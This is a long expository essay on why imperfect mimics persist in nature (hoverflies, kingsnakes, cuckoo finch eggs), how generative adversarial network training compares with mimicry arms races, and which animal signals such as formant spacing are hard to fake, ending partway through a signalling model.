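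A mimic's *model* is the dangerous species it resembles. A hoverfly's model is a wasp, which is a bird's genuine partner in the sense that the bird gains by leaving it alone. If a closer resemblance brings more protection, natural selection should keep improving the hoverfly's mimicry until birds can no longer tell the fly from a wasp.

### Four kinds of explanation

*Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2013) sorts 11 hypotheses for why imperfect mimics persist into four groups. Several of these hypotheses can be true of the same species.

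| Explanation | Why the mimic stays imperfect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human misperception | Predators do not notice the flaws that people see | Predators tell the mimic from its model |
| Genetic or developmental constraint | Better mimics would survive more often, but the species has not yet been able to produce them | Artificially improved mimics survive no better |
| Relaxed selection | Better mimics would survive no more often, or hardly more | Mimics are no more accurate where models are rarer or less dangerous |
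| Trade-off | Better mimics would do worse overall | Fitness keeps rising all the way to a perfect match |

Some mimics may look imperfect to humans but not to predators. This seems to explain one flaw in the scarlet kingsnake, whose red rings touch black ones, while the coral snake's red rings touch yellow ones. In *Predator Cognition Permits Imperfect Coral Snake Mimicry*, Kikuchi and Pfennig (2010) tested wild predators and found no sign that they use the order of the rings. The explanation works less well for hoverflies. Pigeons trained to avoid pictures of wasps gave full protection to hoverflies that matched a wasp only 50% by measurement, but people later ranked the same kinds of insect much as the pigeons had.

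Delay is one constraint on mimicry, as when a model changes and its mimic has not yet caught up. The European ant *Camponotus lateralis* mimics several better-defended ants. One of these models has a reddish head and a blackish middle section, but *Evolutionary arms race in ant-ant mimicry* reports that *C. lateralis* workers living alongside it lack this contrast and look more like a different model that lives elsewhere.

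Some spiders that imitate ants may face a trade-off. Most predators avoid ants, but a few specialise in eating them, and the spiders that look most like ants seem to be slower to escape.

Relaxed selection and human misperception are easy to confuse because predators leave poor mimics alone in both cases. Making the model harmless to attack would distinguish them. Predators that had spared the mimics out of caution would start to attack them, while predators that could not tell mimic from model would still treat the two alike.

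### How a dangerous model protects poor mimics

Relaxed selection follows from the rule for the best threshold. The more a sting harms a bird compared with missing a meal, the less an insect has to look like a wasp for the bird to be better off avoiding it.

The table shows how often a bird with the best threshold would spare mimics of different quality, in an example where half of the insects are mimics and the average mimic is three standard deviations from the average wasp.

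| Mimic's distance from the average wasp | Spared if a sting is as harmful as a missed meal | Spared if a sting is 20 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 31% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 69% | 93% |
| 0 | 93% | 99% |

A mimic one standard deviation away would gain 24 percentage points by becoming perfect when the sting is mild, but only 6 when it is severe. With a severe sting, selection still favors accuracy, but so weakly that even a slight disadvantage of looking more like a wasp could outweigh it. Relaxed selection and a trade-off can therefore work together. A severe sting also makes a crude resemblance more valuable, since moving from three standard deviations away to two gains 38 points instead of 24.

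Poor mimics should also be safer when wasps are more common. They should be less safe when they are more nutritious, because a predator that spares them misses a better meal. Larger hoverflies, which offer predators more food, do tend to be more accurate mimics, according to Kikuchi and Pfennig's review.

### Printing insects that do not exist

Living species show only a few degrees of resemblance to wasps, so Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) made intermediate forms for *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. They photographed dead flies and wasps from 36 angles, built a 3D image of each, and calculated forms 25%, 50% and 75% of the way from fly to wasp in shape, colour, pattern and size. They then 3D-printed these in full-colour plastic. One series started from a fly that does not mimic wasps, one from a moderately accurate hoverfly mimic, and one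 from a very accurate hoverfly mimic.

Wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge learned to open dishes with a printed insect on each lid. Dishes with a fly contained a mealworm, and dishes with a wasp were empty. At first the birds showed no preference, but after three weeks 88% of the first 15 dishes they opened at each feeder had flies. The researchers then added dishes with images intermediate between the fly and the wasp, all containing mealworms. Within about ten days the birds were opening the wasp dishes last, after even the mimics that were 75% wasp. To human eyes, the best of these mimics look more like wasps than any living hoverfly does.

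Great tits can therefore see the flaws in hoverfly mimicry, which counts against the idea that the mimics look imperfect to humans but not to these birds. But a bird that made a mistake found only an empty dish, so the experiment does not show how choosy the birds would be if a wasp could sting them.

To find out which traits matter, Taylor and colleagues trained newly hatched chicks in the same way and tested them with 31 combinations of shape, colour, pattern and size. The chicks opened every dish, so the researchers measured hesitation. The median chick took 1.28 seconds to peck at a wasp and 0.86 seconds to peck at a fly. Colour had the clearest effect, followed by size, although the fly was only 2 mm longer than the wasp. Pattern and shape mattered less, so a hoverfly with the right colours may lose little protection by keeping a fly's shape.

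The researchers also tested mantises, jumping spiders and crab spiders, which they taught to avoid wasps by prodding them with a printed one.

| Predator | Measure of protection | Least wasp-like form that was about as safe as a wasp |
|---|---|---|
| Great tit | How late birds opened the dish | None of the mimics |
| Jumping spider | Fewer aggressive acts | 75% wasp |
| Crab spider | Fewer aggressive acts | 50% wasp, though the trend was less clear |
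| Mantis | Time before striking | 50% wasp |

A mimic's protection from great tits keeps increasing as it looks more like a wasp, but its protection from mantises rises steeply and then levels off. A hoverfly that mainly has to fool mantises would therefore gain little from improving its resemblance beyond the halfway point. However, only eight mantises were tested, too few to rule out a small further benefit. The birds were also rewarded with food and never punished, while the mantises were punished and never rewarded with food, so the difference may reflect these incentives as well as eyesight.

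None of the graphs had the peak at an intermediate form that a trade-off in protection would require. Taylor and colleagues looked for such a peak in a further experiment with great tits and a few blue tits, adding a second wasp species as a model. Insects that looked halfway between the two wasps were no safer than insects that resembled one wasp to the same degree but did not resemble the other. An intermediate form might still help in the wild if some predators had learned to avoid one wasp and some the other, whereas the birds in this experiment each met both.

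### Punishing mistakes with electric shocks

Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested how the harm done by a model affects tolerance of imperfect mimics. Thirty staff and students at a British university each judged 30 rectangles made of blue and yellow pixels. Each pixel had a 50% chance of being blue in the models, while in the mimics this chance ranged from 20% to 80%. Participants gained a point for attacking a mimic and lost one for attacking a model. Attacking a model also triggered a wristband, which gave some participants a mild electric shock and others only a vibration.

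Participants who risked a shock spared poorer mimics, on average 5.6 percentage points further from an even mix of colours. They also hesitated longer before attacking anything that looked like a model, and in nature such a delay could give prey time to escape. This is what relaxed selection predicts. Pike and Burman had also predicted that the shock would make people better at avoiding the models themselves, but it did not clearly do so. Participants avoided 93% of models overall, which left little room for improvement.

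The evidence from animals is less clear. An earlier experiment gave great tits artificial prey, with models that tasted either slightly or very bitter. Mimics of the more bitter models survived somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison of salamanders found no link between how toxic a model was and how closely its mimic resembled it. Pike and Burman suggest that bitterness may be too mild a deterrent, since birds will tolerate bitter food, whereas a wasp sting can stop them from feeding.

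### Where models are common or rare

Scarlet kingsnakes live alongside coral snakes from Florida to southern North Carolina, and without them further north. David Pfennig and colleagues made 1,200 life-size replicas of ringed snakes, according to Scientific American's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics*. In *Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their model*, Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig report that predators avoided the ringed replicas only where coral snakes lived.

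Within the coral snake's range, kingsnakes copy its proportions of red and black more closely where coral snakes are rarer. In PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It's Venomous*, Pfennig explains that coral snakes are so abundant in Florida that predators do best to avoid anything that looks like one. At the northern edge of the range, where coral snakes are scarce, a predator can more safely attack a snake it is unsure about, so only good mimics are safe.

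In *High-model abundance may permit the gradual evolution of Batesian mimicry*, Kikuchi and Pfennig (2009) compared attacks on camouflaged snakes, accurate mimics and intermediate forms. Where coral snakes were rare, predators attacked the intermediate forms most. Where coral snakes were abundant, predators attacked the intermediate forms no more than the others. The kingsnake's ancestors were camouflaged, so its mimicry could have evolved in small steps only where models were common, but selection for the final steps toward accurate mimicry is weak there.

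These results count against an explanation based on kinship. If models are rare and only mildly harmful, predators may start to attack all their lookalikes once the mimics become too accurate. A mimic with imperfect relatives nearby could benefit, because predators would concentrate on the worst mimics. Mimicry should therefore be least accurate where models are rare, but researchers found the opposite in kingsnakes.

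Mimicry breaks down where models are absent. Predators attack kingsnakes outside the coral snake's range more often than they attack less conspicuous snakes, and these kingsnakes have evolved much more red on their backs than coral snakes have. Mimics are therefore most accurate where models are scarce but still present.

Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, found a similar pattern in tropical butterflies. They put out 500 paper replicas of a mimic and 500 of its presumably toxic model in each of two countries. In Costa Rica, where the two species are about equally common, birds attacked 56 mimics and 30 models. In Ecuador, where the model is much more common, they attacked 9 mimics and 10 models. The ratios differ in the predicted direction, but Ecuador had only 19 attacks, and chance alone would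 produce a difference this large about 15% of the time.

### What else a predator knows

The predators discussed so far judge prey only by appearance. In 2006 Øistein Holen and Rufus Johnstone modelled predators that also use the place and time of an encounter. Holen and other colleagues later reported evidence that predators use these cues to tell prey apart.

The earlier example of a severe sting shows how this could work. Suppose mimics make up 10% of wasp-like insects in one meadow and 90% in another. If a bird knows these proportions and uses the best threshold for each meadow, it will spare a mimic two standard deviations from the average wasp 89% of the time in the first but only 41% in the second. A perfect mimic would be safe at least 96% of the time in both. The poor mimic would therefore gain little from looking better where wasps are common, but a lot where they are rare. The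 same reasoning applies to mimics that are active early in the year, before wasps become common.

A mimic's protection also depends on predators remembering its model. *Do Mimic Hoverflies Spatially Match Their Bumblebee Models?* points out that birds forget what they have learned, so a mimic is at greater risk if they seldom meet its model.

Predators may also learn cruder distinctions than they can see. Chittka and Osorio suggest that birds in a hurry may avoid anything like a wasp rather than take a closer look, or may learn a general rule such as "avoid stripes". Such a rule could explain why harmless European snakes need only a viper's triangular head or its zigzag back, not both, for full protection. Relaxed selection along a single axis of resemblance can explain this only if predators first combine the two cues into one score.

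In *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, McLean and Herberstein (2021) tested four explanations on Australian spiders and insects that mimic ants. One was *information limitation*, in which a predator avoids doubtful prey and so never learns enough to recognise poor mimics. The researchers recorded 160 walking paths from ants, mimics and other small animals, then trained a statistical classifier either on all three groups or without the mimics, to represent a predator that had never sampled one. The classifier recognised 74% of the mimics as safe to eat when trained on all three groups, and 56% when trained without mimics. Leaving mimics out of the training also reduced its performance on body shape, from 99% to 85% for outlines seen from above.

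The fully trained classifier mistook 47% of ants for safe prey, compared with 3% for the less informed classifier. The higher error rate would be a serious problem for a predator that ants can injure. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the researchers tested the less informed classifier on the same ants they had used to train it.

They then simulated a predator that learns only from prey it attacks. It learned to attack more than 70% of mimics when they made up a third of all prey, but only 58% when they made up 5%. This adds to the advantage of being rare, because even a predator with excellent eyesight has few chances to learn what a rare mimic looks like.

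The data did not support the other three explanations. Poor mimics did not walk faster or more continuously, either of which might have made them harder to inspect. Species with less ant-like bodies also did not have more ant-like walks, as they would if one kind of mimicry made up for the other or limited it. But this comparison covered only 15 species, and the data are compatible with either a moderate negative correlation or a strong positive one.

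In *Predator decision-making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems*, Sun and Ke modelled how recognition affects the numbers of predators and prey. In their model, the relative abundance of each kind of prey changes how similar mimic and model seem to the predator. This led predators to attack fewer of the mimics that looked least like the model. Populations were also more stable, and mimics more numerous, when the resemblance was intermediate.

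Selection can keep improving a mimic even when the community is stable. An individual that looks slightly more like the model may survive better than its neighbours, even if the whole population suffers once its descendants have spread. Sun and Ke's model therefore helps explain how imperfect mimics can coexist with predators and the species they mimic, but it must be combined with relaxed selection, or some disadvantage of accuracy, to explain why better mimics do not take over.

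### Do these explanations carry over to hosts?

Relaxed selection also applies to brood parasites. However, while a more harmful model makes predators more tolerant of imperfect mimics, a more harmful parasite should make hosts stricter and increase selection for good mimicry. Poorly mimetic eggs are more likely to survive where parasites are rare or where rejecting an egg is risky.

Models and hosts also differ in how easily they can escape their mimics. A wasp with unusual colours may lose its protection, because birds have not learned to avoid it. In their 2013 review, Kikuchi and Pfennig knew of no clear case in nature of a model evolving away from its mimic. But a host benefits from having a rare egg signature, and prinia eggs seem to have been evolving away from cuckoo finch eggs. A delay in the mimic's evolution is therefore a more plausible explanation for imperfect eggs than for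 imperfect hoverflies.

Cuckoo finch eggs lack the scribbles found on prinia eggs. *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* reports that prinias rejected 65% of the parasite eggs with painted scribbles, 57% of those with painted blotches and 62% of those painted only with water. Selection for scribbles may be relaxed because prinias see them but ignore them. Alternatively, people may be misjudging the mimicry because prinias don't see the scribbles at all, since birds are typically about ten times less sensitive to contrast than people. With only 44 eggs, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from scribbles.

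None of the four explanations covers egg signatures, which defeat mimicry because they differ between females of the same host species. A hoverfly that looked exactly like a common wasp would resemble every common wasp that a bird had learned to avoid, but Lund and colleagues estimated that even the African cuckoo's near-perfect eggs fail in most drongo nests.

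## How far does the training of generative adversarial networks match a mimicry arms race?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The *generator* turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures of faces. The *discriminator* receives a mixture of these samples and real photographs, and estimates how likely each is to be real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. A brood parasite and its host have a similar relationship.

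### The game and its ideal end point

Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that *x* is real, and let G(z) be the sample that the generator makes from random input *z*. Goodfellow and colleagues scored the pair by

V = (average of log D(x) over real data) + (average of log[1 − D(G(z))] over generated samples)

Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise V and adjusting the generator to lower it. At each turn, the computer works out the *gradient*, the direction in which small changes to a network's parameters would alter V fastest, and changes the parameters slightly in that direction.

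For a fixed generator, we can work out the best discriminator one value of *x* at a time. If *x* has density p_data among real samples and p_gen among generated ones, it contributes p_data · log D + p_gen · log(1 − D) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D(x) = p_data(x) / [p_data(x) + p_gen(x)]

If the generator reproduces the distribution of real data exactly, the best discriminator gives every sample a one-half probability of being real, so it can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a generator can do no better against the best discriminator. They also proved that training converges to this outcome if the networks can represent any function and the discriminator reaches its best response after every small change in the generator. Real training meets neither condition because it uses finite networks, finite samples and alternating steps. *From Approximation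 to Emergence* (2026) names this gap between theory and practice as one source of instability.

The best discriminator's formula is also Bayes' rule for a guard that meets equal numbers of mimics and genuine partners. With *m*, *B* and *C* as before, the guard should accept if

D(x) > mC / [mC + (1 − m)B]

With B = 1 and C = 3, the cut-off is 0.25 if one individual in ten is a mimic and 0.67 if four in ten are. A discriminator therefore provides evidence for a decision, and the acceptance threshold also accounts for how common mimics are and for the payoffs.

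### How accurate can any judge be?

The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is half the area between their curves. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If real and generated samples are equally common, the most accurate policy is to call a sample real when D(x) is above one half. Let P be the share of real samples in that region and Q the share of generated ones. The policy is right about P of the real samples and 1 − Q of the generated ones, so its accuracy is (1 + P − Q)/2. In this region the real curve is the higher one, so P − Q is the total variation distance, and

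best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

For two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, the separation *d* fixes this limit.

| Separation d | Total variation distance | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

A judge using the same cues cannot do better than these figures, however much training or computing power it has. To improve, it would need more cues or a narrower definition of genuine.

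Hosts judge eggs by a narrower standard than a discriminator does, since each female compares eggs with her own. In the earlier example, egg colour has a standard deviation of 1 between females and 0.3 within a clutch. Parasites that copied the population's full range of eggs would reduce a discriminator to 50% accuracy, which is the end point of GAN training. A female whose eggs have the population's average colour is the easiest to fool, but even she could still classify 77% of eggs correctly if half were foreign. The comparison with her own eggs is also why Lund and colleagues expected drongos to reject most African cuckoo eggs, even though a classifier struggled to tell the two species' eggs apart.

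### Why training can go round in circles

The simplest example of cycling is a toy model called the Dirac-GAN. There is only one real value, 0, and the generator always outputs a single number, θ. The discriminator gives any number *x* the score ψx, where a higher score means "more likely to be real". In a simplified version, the discriminator changes ψ to lower the score of θ, and the generator changes θ to raise it:

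dθ/dt = ψ and dψ/dt = −θ

If θ is positive, the discriminator learns to give positive numbers lower scores. The generator then lowers θ past zero, and the discriminator has to reverse its rule. The sum θ² + ψ² never changes, so θ and ψ circle the solution forever. Takasu's models of oscillating egg appearance behave similarly, because each side responds to the other's recent state.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) attributes cycling to the "non-convex" losses of neural networks, which have many hills and valleys. But training also cycles in the toy model, where the losses are straight lines in each player's own parameter, so non-convexity cannot be the whole cause. The paper also gives a guarantee against cycling for its own method, which trains a simulator against a critic, but the guarantee concerns the average of successive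 versions. In the toy model that average is also at the solution, even though training never settles there.

Penalising the discriminator for a steep slope stops the circling. In the toy model, the penalty adds −γψ to the second equation, and θ and ψ then spiral in to zero. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator becomes flat and no longer pushes the generator away from that match.

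Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues proved in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) that a slope penalty also makes training converge for a newer loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one. The proof applies only if training starts close enough to the solution, and untrained networks start far from it. In the researchers' experiment, training soon broke down when they penalised the slope only on real data, but became stable when they also penalised it on generated samples.

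### Collapse and specialisation

A GAN can also fail by *mode collapse*, in which the generator makes only a few of the kinds of sample in the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this can happen if the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator. Huang and colleagues partly blamed the original loss, which only requires the discriminator to separate real from generated samples. If a single boundary separates them, the generator can move all its samples just past it. The newer loss scores each sample against a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real sample. With both slope penalties, a generator trained on the original loss produced 693 of 1,000 equally common types of image, and one trained on the newer loss produced all 1,000.

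Cuckoo finches lay no olive-green eggs, although many prinias do. This gap resembles a missing mode, but a parasite can benefit from covering fewer egg types. In the earlier example with signature shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, parasites that copied the hosts' proportions matched 38% of nests. If they all copied the most common signature, they would match 50%.

If a generator likewise produced only the most common type, the best discriminator would give that type a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one-third, because it would be overrepresented, and would give the other two types a score of 1. The generator would then do better by switching to one of those two, and might keep switching from type to type. A host female cannot detect overrepresentation, because she only checks whether an egg resembles her own. Instead, selection for rarer host signatures eventually removes the parasites' advantage. If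 host signatures never changed, total collapse would remain the parasites' best strategy.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, identified another reason GANs are unstable. The objective specifies what the generator's output should look like overall, but not which random input should produce which output. Infinitely many pairings are equally good, and the generator keeps drifting between them. Adding a term that favours outputs close to their inputs made training much more stable. Cuckoo finches can drift less in this way because daughters inherit their mother's type of egg.

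### Where the comparison breaks down

A GAN's generator imitates real photographs, which do not change in response, whereas cuckoo finch eggs mimic prinia eggs, which seem to have been evolving away from them. A GAN is a closer match for Batesian mimicry, where there is little evidence that the mimicked species evolve away from their mimics, and closer still for camouflage, since tree bark does not evolve in response to moths. *Metacognition as a Consequence of Competing Evolutionary Time Scales* proposes coupling two GANs so that each learns the traits of the other population, which would allow both sides to change.

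In some cases the receiver may hardly be evolving. In *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes*, Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025) compare GANs with butterflies that have evolved to look like dead leaves, but note that birds' visual systems have changed relatively little. They also warn that this kind of resemblance can evolve towards more or less variety, depending on the environment and on how predators perceive and learn.

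During training, a discriminator always receives correct labels for which samples are real. A young warbler has no such labels when she learns what her own eggs look like, so if a cuckoo has already laid in her nest, she may misimprint, learning the cuckoo's egg as one of her own. To reproduce this error in a GAN, a researcher would have to label some generated samples as real.

The generator also gets much more detailed feedback than a parasite does. The gradient passes back through the discriminator, so for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels it shows how to change each of almost 200,000 numbers to make the picture more convincing. When a host rejects a cuckoo egg, the cuckoo gets no information about what was wrong with it. Selection can still improve the mimicry over generations, but only by favouring variants that already exist. A developer could train impostor AI agents using gradients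 from a similarity test, if gradients can pass through the test.

The gradient helps the generator little when the discriminator is almost certain that a sample is fake, because log(1 − D) is then nearly flat and a slightly better fake hardly changes the score. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D instead, which makes the gradient 99 times as large when D is 0.01. Parasites cannot change their objective in this way. If hosts reject every crude egg, a slightly less crude one survives no better, just as intermediate coral snake mimics had no advantage where coral snakes were rare.

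Generators and parasites do share a tendency to match what the judge checks rather than the original. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, explain that a generator can exploit a fixed judge by producing pictures that score well but contain visible flaws. They avoid this by training the judge along with the generator. Similarly, prinias ignore the scribbles on their own eggs, and cuckoo finch eggs lack them.

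The 2014 game is *zero-sum*, so whatever one network gains, the other loses. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that this version is of interest mainly because it is easy to analyse. Training the generator to raise log D makes the game no longer zero-sum. Biological payoffs are further from zero-sum. For example, a warbler that throws one of its own eggs out of an unparasitised nest loses that egg without any cuckoo benefiting.

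Skill at mimicry or detection also reduces an animal's fitness in other ways, whereas the GAN objective ignores how much computation each network uses. In Sheehan and Reeve's model, where effort reduces every party's fitness, the receiver's accuracy usually settles at one half only if the mimic and the genuine partner have equal stakes. Perfect mimicry is the natural end point of a GAN because the game has no penalty that could outweigh the benefit of the last improvements.

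### Simulated camouflage and signals

*CamoGAN* (Talas, Fennell and colleagues, 2019) uses a GAN to simulate an arms race directly, with the generator designing a prey animal's camouflage and the discriminator playing the predator. *GANmouflage* (2022), which applies adversarial training to hiding three-dimensional objects, describes *CamoGAN*'s prey as simple triangular moths on synthetic tree bark. *CamoGAN*'s patterns became progressively harder to find, and human volunteers found them harder to spot than two recognised kinds of camouflage. This shows that a GAN can design good camouflage, at least against human eyes. It is weaker evidence about how camouflage evolves, because the generator is trained on gradients from the discriminator and real moths get none from birds.

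In *Coevolution of Camouflage*, Reynolds (2023) simulated prey that evolve by mutation and selection instead of following a gradient. The simulation has 400 prey, which are patterned disks, and 40 predators, which are neural networks. At every step, the program places three prey on part of a photograph, and three predators guess where the most conspicuous one is. If the best guess lands on a prey, the predator that made it eats that prey, and a mutated offspring of the other two prey replaces it. A predator that has caught too little may starve, and a mutated copy of a survivor replaces it. Predators also learn during their lives from the pictures they have seen.

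Effective camouflage often evolved within 12,000 steps, so prey can improve through survival, recombination and mutation alone. Reynolds suggests that runs nearly always succeed on easy backgrounds but may succeed only a third to half of the time on hard ones, such as photographs with large areas of a single colour. Most of the published pictures were hand-picked. Reynolds tracked progress by testing prey against a predator that never changed, so the curves show that camouflage improved but not how far the evolving predators kept up.

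Other researchers have replaced the simulated judge with a living one. *CamoEvo* is a toolbox in which people search for camouflaged targets, and their results determine which patterns reproduce. *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns* extends it to wild birds, which attack artificial prey with food hidden inside. The order in which the birds attack the prey guides the next generation of patterns. Using real birds means researchers don't have to assume that a neural network sees as a bird does.

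Kozyrev (2024), in *Lotka-Volterra Model with Mutations and Generative Adversarial Networks*, goes in the opposite direction and describes GANs with equations from ecology. Here the real data are grass, discriminators are the herbivores that feed on it, and generators are predators that hunt the discriminators. Leaving out some constants, the equations for a given type of discriminator, with population *f*, and a given type of generator, with population *g*, are

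df/dt = mutation + (food from the data) · f − (predation by generators) · f

dg/dt = mutation − C · g + (discriminators caught) · g

Mutation spreads each population over neighbouring types. Generators, the predators, are most effective when their distribution is close to that of the discriminators, their prey, so they quickly deplete any narrow concentration of discriminators. Kozyrev argues that this prevents *overfitting*, in which a network learns the quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern.

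The paper is purely theoretical and contains no simulations. Its most useful addition to an ordinary GAN, for the study of parasites, is population size. The term −C · g means that generators die out without prey, much as specialist parasites do once too many hosts reject their eggs. The model also allows cycles in both numbers and types.

Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, studied imitation between agents whose interests did not conflict. Two simulated agents had to reach the same square to collect a resource, and resources sometimes gave off signals. In some runs, the agents could produce the same signals. An agent that had learned to approach a resource's signal would also approach a partner that imitated it, and both would benefit.

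When the researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, the average reward was 11.9 if the agents could copy one of the resources' five signals, 8.5 if they had the same five signals as the resources, and 9.8 if they shared none. Results without shared signals varied greatly between runs. In the runs with one shared signal, the agents imitated it more as their performance rose quickly, then less as it levelled off. Imitation helped communication start, but later it mattered whether agents could tell a resource's signal from a partner's. Receivers can therefore gain from distinguishing imitators from what they imitate, even when the imitators pose no threat.

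### What has replaced GANs?

GANs no longer lead image generation. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) reported that diffusion models produced better images than GANs and covered more of the variety in the real data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images, then makes new images by starting from pure noise. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes the methods that followed: flow matching, which learns a more direct path from noise to image; autoregressive models, which predict an image piece by piece; and hybrids that combine the two. Among recent systems, *LogicVal* (2026) classes Qwen-Image as a diffusion model, FLUX.1-dev as flow matching and GPT Image as autoregressive.

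These models learn to imitate from examples of the originals, without an opponent. Egg mimicry in brood parasites depends on an opponent, because selection on how well the eggs match acts through the hosts' decisions to accept or reject them.

GANs are still useful where speed or model size matters. They make an image in one pass, whereas diffusion models usually need tens to hundreds. Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision-centric generative AI models* that, on one set of small images, a GAN with 9.4 million parameters scored about as well as diffusion models three to twelve times its size.

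Adversarial training is also still used as a finishing step for other models. In 2025 Lin and colleagues noted that many of the best models that generate images in a few steps use it for final refinement. *TwinFlow* (2025) tries to avoid a separate discriminator because one adds complexity, but acknowledges that existing few-step methods struggle to make good images in a single step without one.

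The 2026 experiments by Lin and colleagues give the clearest evidence that training against a discriminator can improve a generator. They took a flow-matching model that had already been through its training images 1,400 times and trained it for ten more rounds against a discriminator. Its score on a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, fell from 8.26 to 3.63. When the model instead had ten more rounds of ordinary training, its score was 8.64.

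## Are there cues that mimics cannot fake?

A GAN's generator can in principle copy whatever the discriminator checks, because it can change any pixel of its picture, but animals have less freedom. A small alligator, for example, cannot easily sound like a large one because its vocal tract, the passage from the voice source to the mouth, is too short. The vocal tract strengthens certain frequencies, called *formants*, which are closer together when the tract is longer. Reber, Janisch and colleagues (2017) found in *Formants provide honest acoustic cues to body size in American alligators* that formant spacing was a highly reliable guide to adult size in both sexes, in and out of water.

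An *index signal* is one that low-quality animals cannot fake because its form is causally tied to the quality it indicates, here body size. The term's usual meaning comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper. They also reserve "cue" for a trait that has not evolved to convey information, as Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) explain in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*. By that usage, formant spacing is only a cue unless bellowing evolved partly to advertise size. Elsewhere in this discussion, "cue" means any perceivable trait that a receiver uses.

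A *costly signal* is one that a low-quality animal could fake only by losing more than it would gain. *Why not lie* describes a signalling game between pairs of blue jays. When the two birds' interests conflicted, signallers deceived their partners if signals cost little, and deceived them much less if signals cost more. When their interests agreed, signallers were honest regardless of cost.

A *shared secret*, such as a password, is reliable only while the wrong individuals don't know it. Once a mimic learns the secret, it may be physically able to use it and may benefit from doing so.

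### What an index needs

An index can keep mimics out only if the quality causes the cue, mimics cannot produce the cue without the quality, and the receiver can read the cue accurately. Studies of animal voices have tested all three conditions.

Across species of primates and carnivores, larger animals have lower calls. But pitch depends on how fast tissue vibrates in the voice source, and that rate is only loosely related to body size. *Harsh is large* reports that pitch correlates weakly at best with size among people of the same sex and age group. In the alligators, too, measures thought to reflect the source did not predict size.

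Formants are a better cue to body size because the vocal tract grows in proportion to the rest of the body. *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* traces the evidence from rhesus macaques to dozens of other mammals, and the relationship between formants and size holds even among animals of the same sex and age. If the tract behaves like a tube closed at one end, the spacing between formants is the speed of sound divided by twice the tube's length. With sound travelling at 350 metres per second, a 50 cm tract gives a spacing of 350 Hz and a 60 cm tract gives 292 Hz.

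An animal that can lengthen its vocal tract can lower its formants and sound larger than it is. Red deer stags have an unusually low larynx, and they pull it lower still when roaring at rivals, according to *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*. Charlton and Reby (2016), in *The evolution of acoustic size exaggeration in terrestrial mammals*, compared many species and found that males had lower formants than their size predicts in species where males are much larger than females. Pitch showed no such pattern. Sexual selection has therefore favoured exaggeration of formants, the more reliable cue to size.

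A cue can remain useful even when it is exaggerated. Suppose large stags have vocal tracts of 55 cm on average and small ones 50 cm, with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm in each group, so that the averages are *d* = 2 standard deviations apart. If only the small stags lengthen their tracts by 10%, the averages become equal and *d* falls to about zero. If all the stags do it, the averages become 60.5 and 55 cm, the standard deviations also grow by 10%, and *d* is 2 again. Receivers will then overestimate the size of every stag unless they update their template.

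Receivers can also fail to use a good index. People strongly associate low pitch with large size, even though pitch is only weakly related to size within a sex. A speaker who lowers his pitch can therefore seem bigger without changing his formants. Listeners can still judge relative size from voices, so the bias does not remove all the useful information, but it makes exaggerating size easier for an impostor than faking the index itself would be.

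### Why the link survives

Emlen, Warren and colleagues (2012), in *A Mechanism of Extreme Growth and Reliable Signaling in Sexually Selected Ornaments*, proposed that ornaments and weapons grow so large because their cells are unusually sensitive to insulin and related growth factors. These hormones depend on nutrition, so a poorly fed male would grow a small ornament. This explains how ornament size comes to reflect a male's condition, but not why natural selection preserves that link, since mutations that break it would let weak males exaggerate and might seem bound to spread.

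Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014), in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, added a mechanism of signal growth to a model of costly signalling. In their model, an index makes the signal honest, and selection can favour it because dishonesty is costly. For example, a mutation that gave a weak male an oversized ornament would disappear if the ornament harmed him more than the extra matings benefited him.

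Their 2018 model shows how large that cost might be. It assumes that a trait has a best size for reasons unrelated to signalling, such as the tail length that suits a bird's flight, and that this best size increases by β for each unit of male quality. With the model's other constants set to 1, the logarithm of a male's fitness is

p − ½(a − n)²

where *p* is the quality that females infer from his signal, *a* is the size of the signal and *n* is the best size for a male of his quality.

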